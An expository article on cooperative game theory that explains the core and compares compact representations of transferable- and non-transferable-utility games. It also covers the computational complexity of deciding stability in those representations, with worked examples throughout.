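# Cooperative games with and without transferable utility: how they are represented, how general they are, and how hard they are to compute with

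## Players, coalitions and what it means to compute a stable outcome

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can gain by acting together when they can make binding agreements. An agreement is binding if something other than the players, such as a court, enforces it. Non-cooperative game theory does not assume that agreements are binding, so an agreement lasts only as long as every party finds it worth keeping. Because agreements in a cooperative game are enforced, the theory can leave out the bargaining that produces them. It starts from what each group could achieve and identifies the agreements that no group would want to break away from.

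The players can be any parties with interests of their own. In *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of carrier companies that each have trucks and deliveries to make and can cut their costs by pooling them. They also describe a firm that wants to set salaries so that no competitor can hire away a whole department. Here the players are the employees, and what a group can achieve is what its members would earn if they left together.

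A coalition is any non-empty group of players, including a single player or the group N of all n players, called the grand coalition. A payoff vector lists each player's utility, a numerical measure of how well the player does. It is feasible for a coalition if the members can secure those payoffs by cooperating. How well a group does often depends on how outsiders respond, but the standard model leaves this out. One way to justify the simplification, which Conitzer and Sandholm mention, is to credit a coalition only with what its members can guarantee themselves whatever outsiders do.

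Now suppose that someone proposes a payoff vector for all n players. A coalition S blocks the proposal if some payoff vector feasible for S gives every member of S strictly more. If Ann would gain by leaving with Bob, while Bob would do exactly as well as before, then Ann and Bob do not block, because Bob has no reason to go. (Some authors use a weaker condition, on which it is enough that one member gains and none loses.)

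The core is the set of payoff vectors that are feasible for the grand coalition and that no coalition blocks. Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints*, trace the idea to Edgeworth in 1881 and credit Gillies (1959) with the formal definition. Their own definition also requires that no feasible alternative make all n players better off at once, and that no player get less than he or she could get alone. These requirements are redundant, because the grand coalition blocks any vector that fails the first and a single player blocks any vector that fails the second.

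A core vector is stable in this sense only, and it may be very unequal. Suppose 1,000 people own one left shoe each, 1,001 people own one right shoe each, and a pair sells for €10. The core contains only the payoff vector that gives €10 to every owner of a left shoe and nothing to anybody else. If any owner of a right shoe got even a cent, the other 2,000 people would share less than €10,000, and they could make €10,000 without that person.

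### Three players who cannot settle

The core can also be empty. Conitzer and Sandholm show this with a game of three players, x, y and z. Together, x and y can secure 2 for x and 1 for y, y and z can secure 2 for y and 1 for z, and x and z can secure 1 for x and 2 for z. A player alone gets 0, and all three together can do no more than form one of these pairs and leave the third player alone.

Player x would rather work with y, y with z, and z with x. There are only four outcomes to check.

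| Who works together | Payoffs to x, y, z | A pair that blocks | What its members gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 2, 1, 0 | yz | y goes from 1 to 2, z from 0 to 1 |
| y and z | 0, 2, 1 | xz | z goes from 1 to 2, x from 0 to 1 |
| x and z | 1, 0, 2 | xy | x goes from 1 to 2, y from 0 to 1 |
| nobody | 0, 0, 0 | any pair | both members gain |

Whenever a pair forms, the player left out can offer 2 to the partner who is getting 1. That partner accepts, which leaves someone else out, and after three such steps the players are back where they began. Letting them throw utility away would not create a stable outcome, since a pair that blocks a payoff vector also blocks every vector that gives its members less. Any agreement among the three therefore leaves two of them with a reason to break it, so the core is empty.

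We have not yet said whether x may give part of the 2 to y. If x may, the pair xy has 3 to share, and (2,1) is one division among many. This is a game with transferable utility, or TU game, in which a single number describes what each coalition can do. If x may not, perhaps because the 2 consists of something nobody else can use, the pair can have (2,1) but not (1.5,1.5). Describing a coalition then takes a set of payoff vectors, and the game is one with non-transferable utility, or NTU game. Ray, in lecture notes on the subject, starts from the sets and introduces the single number as an important special case. In this example, the core is empty with or without transfers. With transfers, all three players together would have 3 to divide. However they divide it, the two who get least have at most 2 between them, but they could get 3 as a pair.

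### The number of coalitions and the length of a description

A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, because each player is either in or out and the empty group is excluded. The core is defined by a condition on every coalition, so applying the definition directly means checking all of them to confirm that a single payoff vector is stable. Three players form only seven coalitions, which can be checked quickly by hand, but thirty players form 1,073,741,823. At a million coalitions per second, a computer would need about 18 minutes for thirty players and about 36,500 years for sixty.

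Working out what a single coalition can achieve can also be hard. For example, finding out how much a group of carriers could save requires planning routes for their pooled trucks, which is already a hard problem. Conitzer and Sandholm assume that this work has been done, at least for the coalitions that matter, and ask how hard it is to find the stable outcomes from the results.

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how an algorithm's running time grows with the length of its input, the number of symbols needed to write the problem down. If the input lists what every coalition can do, its length is exponential in the number of players, n. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that any algorithm that reads such an input takes exponential time in n, yet an algorithm that decides whether the core is empty can run in time polynomial in the length of the input. That algorithm is efficient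 by the usual standard, although nobody could write down the input for sixty players.

The same thing happens with plain numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. Looking for a factor of x by trying every smaller number in turn takes about x divisions. But the computer receives x as a string of digits, and 250 binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in Planck times (an extremely short unit used in physics). Trial division takes exponential time relative to the number of digits.

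Most games worth analysing have some structure that allows a much shorter description. For example, ten separate copies of the three-player game make a game with thirty players, who gain nothing by working across copies. Thirty entries for the pairs and thirty for the single players describe this game completely, provided the reader knows that a coalition with no entry can do only what its parts can do separately. A full listing would cover over a billion coalitions, and the grand coalition alone would have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, feasible payoff vectors, since each trio has four possible outcomes.

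An algorithm given the sixty-entry description has far less to read, but it must also meet a far stricter standard, because its running time must now be modest relative to sixty entries. This is why Chalkiadakis, Elkind and Wooldridge, in their survey of the computational side of cooperative games, treat the search for compact representations and the search for efficient algorithms as closely related issues. A claim that a question about the core is easy or hard means little until we know how the game is written down. Allender, Loui and Regan (2012), in *Complexity Theory*, also ask that a description be concise and not include the answer. For instance, a description of a network should not contain an extra bit indicating whether the network is connected.

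### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, deals mostly with decision problems, which are questions with a yes-or-no answer. Examples are whether a payoff vector is feasible for a given coalition, whether it is in the core, and whether the core contains any vector. Finding a core vector requires a list of numbers instead of a yes or no, but it is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

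The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that on every input of length L it takes at most as many steps as some fixed polynomial in L, such as 5L³. If the description of a game lists every payoff vector that each coalition can secure, then deciding whether any coalition blocks a proposed vector is in P, because an algorithm can compare the proposal with each entry in the list.

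With a compact description there may be no such list to go through, but someone who has found a flaw in a proposal can still demonstrate it to others. To show that (2,1,0) is not in the core of the three-player game, they need only name the pair yz and the payoffs (2,1). Others can then check that yz can secure these payoffs, that y gets 2 rather than 1, and that z gets 1 rather than 0. Such evidence is called a certificate, and even with a thousand players it contains at most a thousand names and a thousand numbers.

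NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does some coalition block this vector?" is in NP, with the blocking coalition and its payoffs as the certificate. coNP is the class of problems in which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this vector free of blocking coalitions?" is in coNP, because the same certificate proves that the answer is no. A "yes" to this second question has no obvious short proof, since it is a claim about all 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions and a list of them would be exponentially long. Placing these problems in NP and coNP this way assumes that one can quickly check whether the coalition can secure the payoffs in the certificate. In a TU game, this takes only a sum and a comparison once the coalition's value is known, but in an NTU game it may be difficult.

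Checking a certificate can be much easier than finding one. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other (a clique, in graph theory) in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A program can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300.

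To show that one problem is at least as hard as another, complexity theorists use a reduction. This is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer, so a fast method for B gives a fast method for A. For example, a clique problem can be turned into a blocking problem. Given a network and a number k, let the users of the network be the players. A group of k or more mutual friends can secure 1 for each member, and any other group can secure only 0 for each. Some coalition then blocks the vector that gives everybody 0 exactly when the network contains k mutual friends. Describing this game takes no more space than describing the network and k, so a fast method for spotting blocking coalitions in games of this type would give a fast method for finding out whether a network has a clique of a given size.

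A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. The clique problem, with k as part of the input, is NP-complete. The blocking problem just described is therefore NP-hard. It is also in NP, because a blocking coalition is easy to check, so it is NP-complete. The opposite question, whether no coalition blocks the vector, is coNP-complete.

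None of this proves that the problems lack fast algorithms, because whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. Fortnow firmly believes that the two differ but did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Whether NP equals coNP is also open. Most specialists expect that they differ, and if they do, no coNP-complete problem has short certificates for "yes" answers. For the core, this would mean that in at least some games a payoff vector can be stable without having a short proof that it is.

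Hardness also concerns the worst inputs. As Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity, P could differ from NP even if existing software works well on the cases people care about. A problem in P can also be impractical to solve, since an algorithm that takes L⁹⁹ steps is polynomial but useless. According to Allender and colleagues, this rarely matters in practice because the vast majority of natural problems in P have algorithms whose running time grows no faster than the fourth power of the input length.

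## Transferable utility: one number for each coalition

A TU game consists of a set N of players and a characteristic function v that gives each coalition S a number v(S), its worth, with v(∅) = 0. Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced games of this form in 1944. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) recounts that they derived the worths from games in strategic form, which specify every player's possible moves. They set v(S) to the amount S could be sure of getting if everyone else formed a single opposing side. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) notes that the model often also assumes that all players know v and that v does not change over time.

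The members of S may divide v(S) however they like, which is realistic mainly when payoffs come in money that everyone values alike. A payoff vector is feasible for S if the members' payoffs add up to at most v(S). Write x(S) for the total that a proposed vector x gives to the members of S. Then S blocks x exactly when v(S) > x(S). If v(S) is larger, the members can leave, give each member what x gave them and split the surplus evenly, so each gains. Conversely, if every member can gain by leaving, v(S) must exceed x(S). The core of a TU game is thus the set of vectors with x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

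### Superadditive, cohesive and convex games

A TU game is superadditive if v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for any two coalitions S and T with no member in common. The usual justification is that two groups that merge can still do whatever they did separately. This argument fails when merging itself has drawbacks, for example when a larger group takes longer to reach decisions.

With three players there are six pairs of disjoint coalitions to check. In the three-player game from the previous section, with transfers allowed, a single player is worth 0, each two-player coalition is worth 3, and the grand coalition is worth 3. The game is superadditive because two single players are worth 0 apart and 3 together, while a single player and a two-player coalition are worth 3 either way. If the grand coalition were worth only 2, the game would not be superadditive, because a single player and a two-player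 coalition would be worth more apart than together.

A game is cohesive if no way of splitting the grand coalition into disjoint coalitions gives a total above v(N). Every superadditive game is cohesive, but a cohesive game need not be superadditive. Suppose a, b and c are worth 1 each. The pair of a and b is worth only 1 because they quarrel, the other two pairs are worth 2, and all three players together are worth 4 because c keeps the peace. Superadditivity fails for a and b, since 1 < 1 + 1, but the game is cohesive because no split of the three players yields more than 3. Cohesiveness matters for stability because a game without it has an empty core. If the parts of some split are worth more than v(N) in total, any division of v(N) gives at least one part less than its worth, and that part blocks the division.

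Convexity is the most demanding of the three conditions. It requires v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T, including those that overlap. Equivalently, a player who joins a coalition adds at least as much as they would add to any smaller group within it. To verify convexity, it is enough to check that j adds at least as much to T ∪ {i} as to T, for every pair of players i and j and every group T that contains neither.

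The three-player game is not convex, because the pairs xy and yz, which overlap in y, are worth 3 + 3 = 6, while their union and intersection are worth 3 + 0 = 3. It would become convex if the grand coalition were worth 6 or more. A convex game always has a non-empty core, but a game can have a non-empty core without being convex. If the grand coalition were worth 5, for example, the game would still not be convex, but an equal division would give each pair about 3.33, more than the 3 it could get on its own, so no pair would block.

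*Complexity of constructing solutions in the core based on synergies among coalitions* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) describes a setting in which convexity arises naturally. Each medical patent belongs to one of several firms, and each drug has a market value and requires certain patents. A coalition is worth the total value of the drugs it can make. Suppose firms a, b and c hold one patent each. One drug needs the patents of a and b and sells for 4, and another needs all three patents and sells for 6. Then v(ab) = 4, v(abc) = 10, and every other coalition is worth 0. Firm b adds nothing to c, 4 to a, and 10 to a and c together.

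This depends heavily on each patent having one owner. *Coalitional Skill Games* (Bachrach and Rosenschein, 2008) studies a similar model in which several players may have the same skill. If a and b can each complete the same task alone, and the task pays 4 only once, then v(a) = v(b) = v(ab) = 4 and the game is not even superadditive.

### The full table and the counting argument

In *Marginal Contribution Nets*, Ieong and Shoham propose four criteria for judging a representation of games: which games it can express, how much space it takes, how fast its algorithms run, and how easy it is to use. A table of all 2ⁿ worths does well on most of these. It can hold any game, it needs no labels because the coalitions can follow a fixed order, and looking up v(S) takes one step. But it is too long for the recommendation systems and supply chains with more than a hundred participants that Ieong and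 Shoham had in mind.

No notation can be short for every game, even if each coalition is worth either 0 or 1. There are 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, so there are 2^(2ⁿ − 1) such games. Each game needs its own description, and there are fewer than 2^(L + 1) strings of at most L bits, so describing every game requires L to be at least 2ⁿ − 1, the length of the table. For 30 players, that is about 134 megabytes. The same count shows that fewer than one in a thousand of these games has a description even eleven bits shorter than the table.

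Even among convex games, which are well behaved, some need at least 2ⁿ − 1 bits. Suppose a coalition of s members is worth either s² or s² + 1, with the choice made separately for each coalition. The game is convex whatever the choices. If T has t members, the squares give (t + 2)² + t² = 2(t + 1)² + 2, so without the added 1s, the convexity inequality for adding i and j to T holds by a margin of 2. The added 1s reduce that margin by at most 2, so the inequality still holds. There are therefore as many convex games of this kind as there are games with worths of 0 and 1, so some of them need just as many bits.

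Li and Conitzer (2014), in *Complexity of Stability-based Solution Concepts in Multi-issue and MC-net Cooperative Games*, accept that any notation able to express all games needs exponential space for some of them. In practice, a notation's usefulness depends on which games it describes compactly. Ieong and Shoham add that a notation made for one family of games can be shorter than any general one, but may lack efficient algorithms.

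### Weighted graphs

Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, take the players to be the nodes of a graph and put a number, or weight, on each edge. A coalition is worth the total weight of the edges that have both ends inside it. Their example is a group of cities that must divide the income from the highways connecting them. A game with n players needs at most n(n − 1)/2 weights, which is 435 for 30 players.

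Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2008) point out in *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* that a graph with four players and five edges encodes 16 worths. Suppose the edge ab has weight 4, ac has 1, bc has 3, bd has 2 and cd has −1. A coalition's worth is the sum of the weights of the edges between its members, so v(abc) = 4 + 1 + 3 = 8.

| Number of members | Worths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
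| 1 | 0 for each player |
| 2 | ab 4, ac 1, ad 0, bc 3, bd 2, cd −1 |
| 3 | abc 8, abd 6, acd 0, bcd 4 |
| 4 | abcd 9 |

Players c and d are worth 0 apart and −1 together, so this game is not superadditive. Li and Conitzer note that a game on a graph is superadditive exactly when no edge has negative weight, and that it is then also convex. Checking the sign of each edge is therefore enough to test for either property.

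Cohesiveness is the weakest of the three conditions, but on a graph it is the hardest to check. Splitting N into two groups loses the weight of the edges between them, and these edges are called a cut. The grand coalition does worse than some split exactly when the graph has a cut of negative total weight. This also covers splits into three or more groups. Adding up the cuts around each group counts every lost edge twice, so if the total lost weight is negative, at least one of those cuts is negative. In the example every cut is positive. The smallest separates d from the rest and has weight 2 − 1 = 1. If cd had weight −3 instead, that cut would have weight −1, and a, b and c would be worth 8 without d but only 7 with d. Four players have only seven cuts, but the number roughly doubles with each added player, and Deng and Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether a graph has a negative cut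 is NP-complete.

When a game is not cohesive, the best way to split the players into coalitions can be hard to find. *Optimal Coalition Structures in Cooperative Graph Games* (Bachrach, Kohli and colleagues, 2011) shows that this is true even for games on planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. Many other problems are easier on planar graphs.

Graphs are compact, but they cannot represent most games because every worth has to be a sum of effects between two players. The three-player game above is one they cannot represent. Each edge would need weight 3 to give the pairs their worth, but the grand coalition would then be worth 9 instead of 3. We could correct this by adding a weight of −6 for the three players as a group. This is the coalition's Harsanyi dividend, the part of its worth that does not come from the dividends of the smaller coalitions inside it. Every game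 has exactly one set of dividends, and v(S) is the sum of the dividends of S and of all the smaller coalitions inside it.

This suggests a middle way between graphs and the full table, which is to allow dividends only for coalitions of up to k players. Game theorists call such games k-additive. For a fixed k, the length of the description grows no faster than nᵏ. With 30 players and k = 3, it has 4,525 entries, compared with more than a billion in the table. But games with short descriptions can still be hard to compute with. According to Tiwary, Grabisch and colleagues (2026), in *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games*, convexity can be tested in polynomial time for k up to 3, but the problem is NP-hard from k = 4. They also prove that, from the same k, convexity has no short certificates in general unless NP equals coNP.

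### Marginal contribution nets

In 2005 Ieong and Shoham proposed describing a game by a set of rules, called a marginal contribution net, or MC-net. Each rule has a pattern and a value. The pattern lists players who must be in the coalition and may also list players who must be absent. The worth of a coalition is the sum of the values of all rules whose pattern it fits, or 0 if it fits none.

Skibski (2020), in *Algorithmic Coalitional Game Theory*, gives an example with three rules. If we call the players a, b and c, the first rule adds 7 when a and b are both present, the second adds 3 when a is present and c is absent, and the third adds 2 when c is present.

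| Coalition | a and b: 7 | a without c: 3 | c: 2 | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 3 | – | 3 |
| ab | 7 | 3 | – | 10 |
| ac | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| bc | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| abc | 7 | – | 2 | 9 |

Adding c brings in 2 but removes the 3 that a and b had before, so the grand coalition is worth less than ab on its own. An MC-net can therefore express games that are not superadditive. It can express any game, because one rule for each coalition, with the coalition's dividend as its value, is always enough. Our three-player game needs four rules, with a value of 3 for each pair and −6 for all three players. A weighted graph becomes an MC-net of the same size, with one rule for each edge.

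Letting rules require a player's absence can save a lot of space. Suppose every coalition is worth 1, whatever its size, because its members all have the same information and one copy is enough. If rules can only require players to be present, we need one for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions: 1 for each player, −1 for each pair to undo the double counting, 1 for each group of three, and so on. If rules can also require absence, n rules are enough: 1 for player 1, 1 for player 2 if player 1 is absent, 1 for player 3 if players 1 and 2 are absent, and so on. Each coalition then fits only the rule for its lowest-numbered member. Ieong and Shoham use such rules to describe a recommendation system in which a group is worth the total value of the products its members know about, counting each product once.

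In an MC-net, a rule that requires only absences also fits the empty group, so it can make v(∅) differ from 0. Patterns can also be long. In the last example, player 30's rule must name all 30 players. Because MC-nets can express every game, some games need exponentially large ones, by the counting argument. Later authors extended the patterns with "or" and brackets, which shortens the descriptions of more games.

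How easy a description is to compute with depends on the question. The Shapley value, which pays each player their average contribution over all orders in which the players could join, is easy to compute from a graph or an MC-net. On a graph, each player gets half the total weight of their edges, so the payoffs in the four-player example are 2.5 for a, 4.5 for b, 1.5 for c and 0.5 for d. But deciding whether a given payoff vector is in the core is coNP-complete for both notations.

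### Weighted voting games

In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight, and a coalition is worth 1 if its members' weights add up to at least a fixed quota and 0 otherwise. Describing a game with n players takes n + 1 numbers, the n weights and the quota. Majority rule, which graphs cannot express, is the weighted voting game in which every player has a weight of 1 and the quota is just above n/2.

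Weights can be a poor guide to a player's influence. Suppose a has 50 votes, b has 49 and c has 1, and the quota is 51. The winning coalitions are ab, ac and abc, so b can achieve no more than c. Weights of 2, 1 and 1 with a quota of 3 describe the same game.

Weighted votes can express only games in which every coalition is worth 0 or 1, and not all of those. Suppose a game has four players, a, b, c and d, and a coalition wins if it contains both a and b, or both c and d. No weights can describe this game. Since ab and cd win, each must reach the quota, so the four weights must add up to at least twice the quota. But ac and bd both lose, so the same four weights must also add up to less than twice the quota.

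*Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally* (2012) includes another way to represent games of this kind, by listing the minimal winning coalitions, those that would lose if any member left. Neither this list nor a set of weights is shorter for every game. The game that no weights can describe has just two minimal winning coalitions, ab and cd. For majority rule among 31 players, the list would contain every group of 16, or 300,540,195 coalitions, while the weighted form needs only 32 numbers.

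Finding v(S) only requires adding up the members' weights and comparing the total with the quota, but the Shapley value, which is easy to compute for graphs and MC-nets, is hard to compute here. *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* (2014) credits Deng and Papadimitriou with the proof. A player adds value only to a group that falls short of the quota by no more than that player's weight, and deciding whether such a group exists can require searching for weights that add up to a particular total.

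### Listing only the synergies

The previous section described ten separate trios in sixty entries by leaving out every coalition that could do only what its parts could do separately. Conitzer and Sandholm turn this idea into a general notation that lists only the single players and the coalitions that create synergy. To find v(S), we split S into listed coalitions in the way that gives the highest total. In practice, the notation also saves us from having to find out what the unlisted coalitions could do.

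Suppose the list gives 0 to each of a, b, c and d, 5 to ab, 6 to bc, 4 to cd and 7 to abc. The grand coalition is not on the list, so we have to work out v(N). Splitting the players into abc and d gives 7, and splitting them into bc, a and d gives 6. The best split is ab and cd, which gives 9, although neither pair has the highest worth on the list.

Synergy lists can express every superadditive game and no others. If S and T are disjoint, a split of S and a split of T together form a split of S ∪ T, so merging never reduces the total. The game in which every coalition is worth 1 has no synergy list, because two players worth 1 each would be worth at least 2 together.

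With four players it is easy to try every split, but in general finding v(N) from the list is NP-hard. We can show this by reduction from exact cover by 3-sets, an NP-complete problem. Given 3m items and a collection of groups of three, we have to decide whether m of the groups cover all the items without overlapping. To turn this into a game, we make the items the players, list each group with worth 3, and give single players worth 0. Then v(N) = 3m if an exact cover exists, and v(N) ≤ 3m − 3 otherwise.

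With six players and the groups abc, cde and def, the grand coalition's value v(N) is 6, because abc and def together include everyone. If aef replaces def, any two of the groups overlap, so v(N) is only 3. With 300 players and a thousand groups, v(N) is 300 exactly when 100 of the groups cover every player without overlapping. The list fits on a few pages and every number on it is 0 or 3, but nobody knows a fast general way to compute v(N) from such lists. Conitzer and Sandholm use the same groups of three, with two extra players, to show that deciding whether the core is empty is hard.

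Computing v(S) is easy when the game is convex. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if two overlapping coalitions in a convex game create synergy, their union does too, so the union must also be on the list. Provided that the list contains no superfluous entries, v(S) can then be found by going through the listed coalitions inside S from the largest to the smallest and taking each one that does not overlap with those already taken. The number of steps is roughly the number of players times the length of the list. In the patent example, the list contains the single firms, ab with 4 and abc with 10, so the method values all three firms at 10 by taking abc. The method can fail when the game is not convex. For the list with ab, bc, cd and abc, it takes abc first and arrives at 7 instead of 9.

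### Worth oracles

A compact description must come with a rule for computing each coalition's worth from it, because the same graph can describe different games. *Complexity of coalition structure generation* (2011) defines matching games as well as the graph games above. In a matching game, a coalition pairs off its members along edges, with each player in at most one pair, and its worth is the highest total weight it can reach this way. In the four-player graph from before, the grand coalition is worth 9 as a graph game but 4 as a matching game, where it does best to pair a with b and leave c and d unpaired.

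It is often convenient to ignore the details of the notation and assume only a procedure, called a worth oracle, that returns v(S) when given S. Greco and colleagues use this idea to study many notations at once. Their basic class contains every notation from which an algorithm can compute v(S) in polynomial time. Graphs, MC-nets and weighted votes all belong to it, so a result proved for the whole class holds for each of them.

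They also define a wider class, in which computing a worth may be slow as long as a short certificate can prove the stated figure correct. Synergy lists do not fit even this class unless NP equals coNP. A split of the players proves that a coalition is worth at least a certain amount, but not that no better split exists. If exact worths always had short certificates, then in the game built from groups of three those certificates would also prove that no exact cover exists whenever there is none.

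An algorithm that can only query an oracle for the values of coalitions may need to ask about nearly every coalition. Suppose we want to know whether a game is cohesive, and every coalition we ask about is worth its number of members. If this holds for all coalitions, the game is cohesive, since every split of the n players is worth exactly n. But if one coalition we have not asked about is worth 1 more than its number of members, then it and the coalition of remaining players are together worth n + 1, and the game is not cohesive. To be certain, we have to ask about all 2ⁿ − 2 coalitions other than N.

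## Non-transferable utility: a set of payoff vectors for each coalition

A TU game gives each coalition a single number, which is enough only if the members can divide it freely. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, separate two assumptions behind this. The rules must allow players to pay each other, and each player must value an extra unit of money the same no matter how much they already have. Either assumption can fail without the other.

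In their example, three players choose between two projects by majority vote. The first project gives 10 to player 1, 10 to player 2 and nothing to player 3. The second gives 15 to player 3 and nothing to the others. If players may buy votes, the vector (5,5,10) is feasible, because the group can choose the first project and players 1 and 2 can each pay 5 to player 3. If players may not buy votes, only (10,10,0) and (0,0,15) are feasible.

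The ban on buying votes also changes which outcomes are stable. With payments, players 1 and 2 can get 20 as a pair, and all three players together can get no more than that, so nothing is left for player 3. But player 3 can form a pair worth 15 with either of them, so each would need at least 15 to stay, and the core is empty. Without payments, (10,10,0) is in the core, because nobody can offer player 1 or player 2 more than 10.

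An NTU game is a pair (N, V), where N is the set of players and V gives each coalition S a feasible set V(S), the set of payoff vectors that S can secure for its members. Each vector has one entry per member, so V(S) is a subset of R^S, which is a line for one player, a plane for two, and three-dimensional space for three. A TU game is the special case in which V(S) consists of all vectors whose entries add up to at most v(S).

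*Games in Coalitional Form* (Kalai 2007) credits the two-player version of this model to Nash in 1950 and the general version to Aumann and Peleg (1960), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*. Some authors, including Aumann (1961) in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, let V(S) consist of vectors for all n players, with any numbers in the entries for players outside S, which differs only in notation.

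### The usual conditions on V(S)

The definition allows V(S) to be any set, but most of the theory relies on some restrictions. Greco and colleagues list the common ones and note that authors do not always require all of them.

The first is that V(S) is non-empty, meaning that every coalition has at least one feasible payoff vector. Greco and colleagues give a game that violates this. Three players can earn 3 together, any smaller coalition earns 0, payoffs must be whole numbers, and players 1 and 2 must receive at least 2 between them. On their own, these two have only 0 to divide and cannot meet this requirement, so V({1,2}) is empty. This causes no problem for the core, because a coalition with an empty feasible set cannot block any outcome.

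V(S) should also be closed, meaning that it contains its boundary. Otherwise there may be no best option. Suppose a player acting alone can get any payoff below 10, but not 10 itself. The player can always get slightly more, so even this one-player game has an empty core. A rule that one partner must get less than half of the profits creates a set that isn't closed, and changing the rule to "at most half" makes it closed.

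A comprehensive set contains every vector that lies below one of its members. This condition is usually justified by free disposal, meaning that players can always throw utility away. It is convenient because the upper boundary of V(S) then describes the whole set. A guaranteed minimum for one player violates this condition. Suppose a worker and an employer together produce €100 a day, and the law sets a minimum daily wage of €60. They can have (60,40) but not (50,40), although (50,40) lies below (60,40).

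Adding the missing vectors to make a set comprehensive never creates a new blocking coalition, because any added vector that gives all members more than a proposal does lies below an original vector that also gives them more. But it does make new proposals feasible, and some of these may be in the core. In the voting example, (10,5,0) becomes feasible for the grand coalition if player 2 can throw away 5. No coalition blocks it. Players 1 and 2 could return to (10,10), but player 1 would gain nothing.

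This happens because the boundary of V({1,2}) has a flat stretch along which player 2 gains and player 1 does not. Peleg and Sudhölter (2014), in *On Bargaining Sets of Convex NTU Games*, call a game non-leveled if no feasible set has such a stretch. In a non-leveled game, whenever a coalition can make one member better off without loss to the others, it can also make every member better off, so it doesn't matter whether blocking requires all members to gain or only one.

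Some limit on payoffs is also necessary, but a cap on what each player can get would be too strict. If two players have 10 to divide and can pay each other any amount, (1000, −990) is feasible, and so are vectors that give the first player even more. Peleg and Sudhölter therefore require only that V(S) be bounded above any given vector: once we fix a minimum payoff for each member of S, there must be a limit on what members can get in the vectors of V(S) that meet all the minimums. With minimums of 0, neither player can get more than 10. A model in which a coalition can make unlimited amounts of a valuable good without giving anything up violates the condition, usually because the modeller has left out a scarce resource.

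The last condition is that V(S) is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its vectors. (This is unrelated to the convex games of the previous section.) The condition fails when goods are indivisible. Greco and colleagues describe producers who assemble parts into finished units and divide the units among themselves. If two producers make three units, they can have (2,1) or (1,2), but not the midpoint (1.5,1.5).

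Lotteries can restore convexity. The two producers could toss a coin for the third unit, which gives each of them 1.5 units on average. This works if we measure utility so that a lottery's value is the average value of its possible results, and if the players accept the toss as binding. Aumann required convexity in 1961, but Peleg and Sudhölter require only the other four conditions.

Aumann's definition also requires superadditivity. For NTU games, this means that if S can secure one payoff vector for its members and a disjoint coalition T can secure another for its own, then S and T together can secure both at once. Peleg and Sudhölter treat superadditivity as a separate property that a game need not have.

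### What a coalition can guarantee and what outsiders can prevent

When the coalitional game is derived from a game in strategic form, V(S) depends on what we assume about outsiders. For TU games, von Neumann and Morgenstern credited S with the total it could be sure of getting. Without transfers, there are two ways to make this precise, and Aumann showed that they can give different sets V(S).

A coalition S is α-effective for a payoff vector if it has a joint strategy that gives every member at least the stated payoff, whatever the outsiders do. It is β-effective if, for every strategy of the outsiders, S has a joint strategy that can depend on that strategy and gives every member at least the stated payoff. In both cases the coalition's joint strategy may be random, with its members' choices correlated.

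Aumann's example has three players. Players 1 and 2 choose a row together, and player 3 chooses a column. The entries are the payoffs to players 1 and 2.

| | Player 3 chooses left | Player 3 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 choose top | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Players 1 and 2 choose bottom | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

The pair is β-effective for (0,0). If player 3 chooses left, the pair replies with bottom, and if player 3 chooses right, it replies with top. If player 3 randomises, the pair can randomise in the opposite proportions. For example, if player 3 chooses left 30% of the time, the pair chooses top 70% of the time, so the outcomes (1,−1) and (−1,1) each occur 21% of the time and cancel out.

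But the pair is not α-effective for (0,0). If it might choose top, player 3 can choose left, and player 2 then loses on average. If it might choose bottom, player 3 can choose right, and player 1 loses on average. The best the pair can do is divide the risk between its members. Tossing a fair coin guarantees −0.5 for each, while choosing top for certain guarantees 0 for player 1 and −1 for player 2.

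With β-effectiveness, V({1,2}) contains every vector in which neither player gets more than 0. With α-effectiveness, the two payoffs must also add up to at most −1, which cuts a triangle off the corner at (0,0). The two sets would be the same if the players could pay each other, because their payoffs add up to 0 in every cell of the table, so whoever gained could compensate the other. The two notions agree in all TU games, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, and Aumann notes that they also agree in all two-player games.

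Any vector that S can guarantee is also one that outsiders cannot prevent, so β-effectiveness never makes V(S) smaller. It may allow more coalitions to block, so the core can shrink. Aumann thought α-effectiveness more straightforward at first sight but suspected that β-effectiveness would prove more significant, because of a result about repeated play. If the players repeat a game forever, the core based on β-effectiveness consists exactly of the average payoffs at which no coalition can gain by changing its strategy. In a repeated game, outsiders can punish a coalition that breaks an agreement, but the threat works only if they can hold its members' payoffs down, which is the condition β-effectiveness captures.

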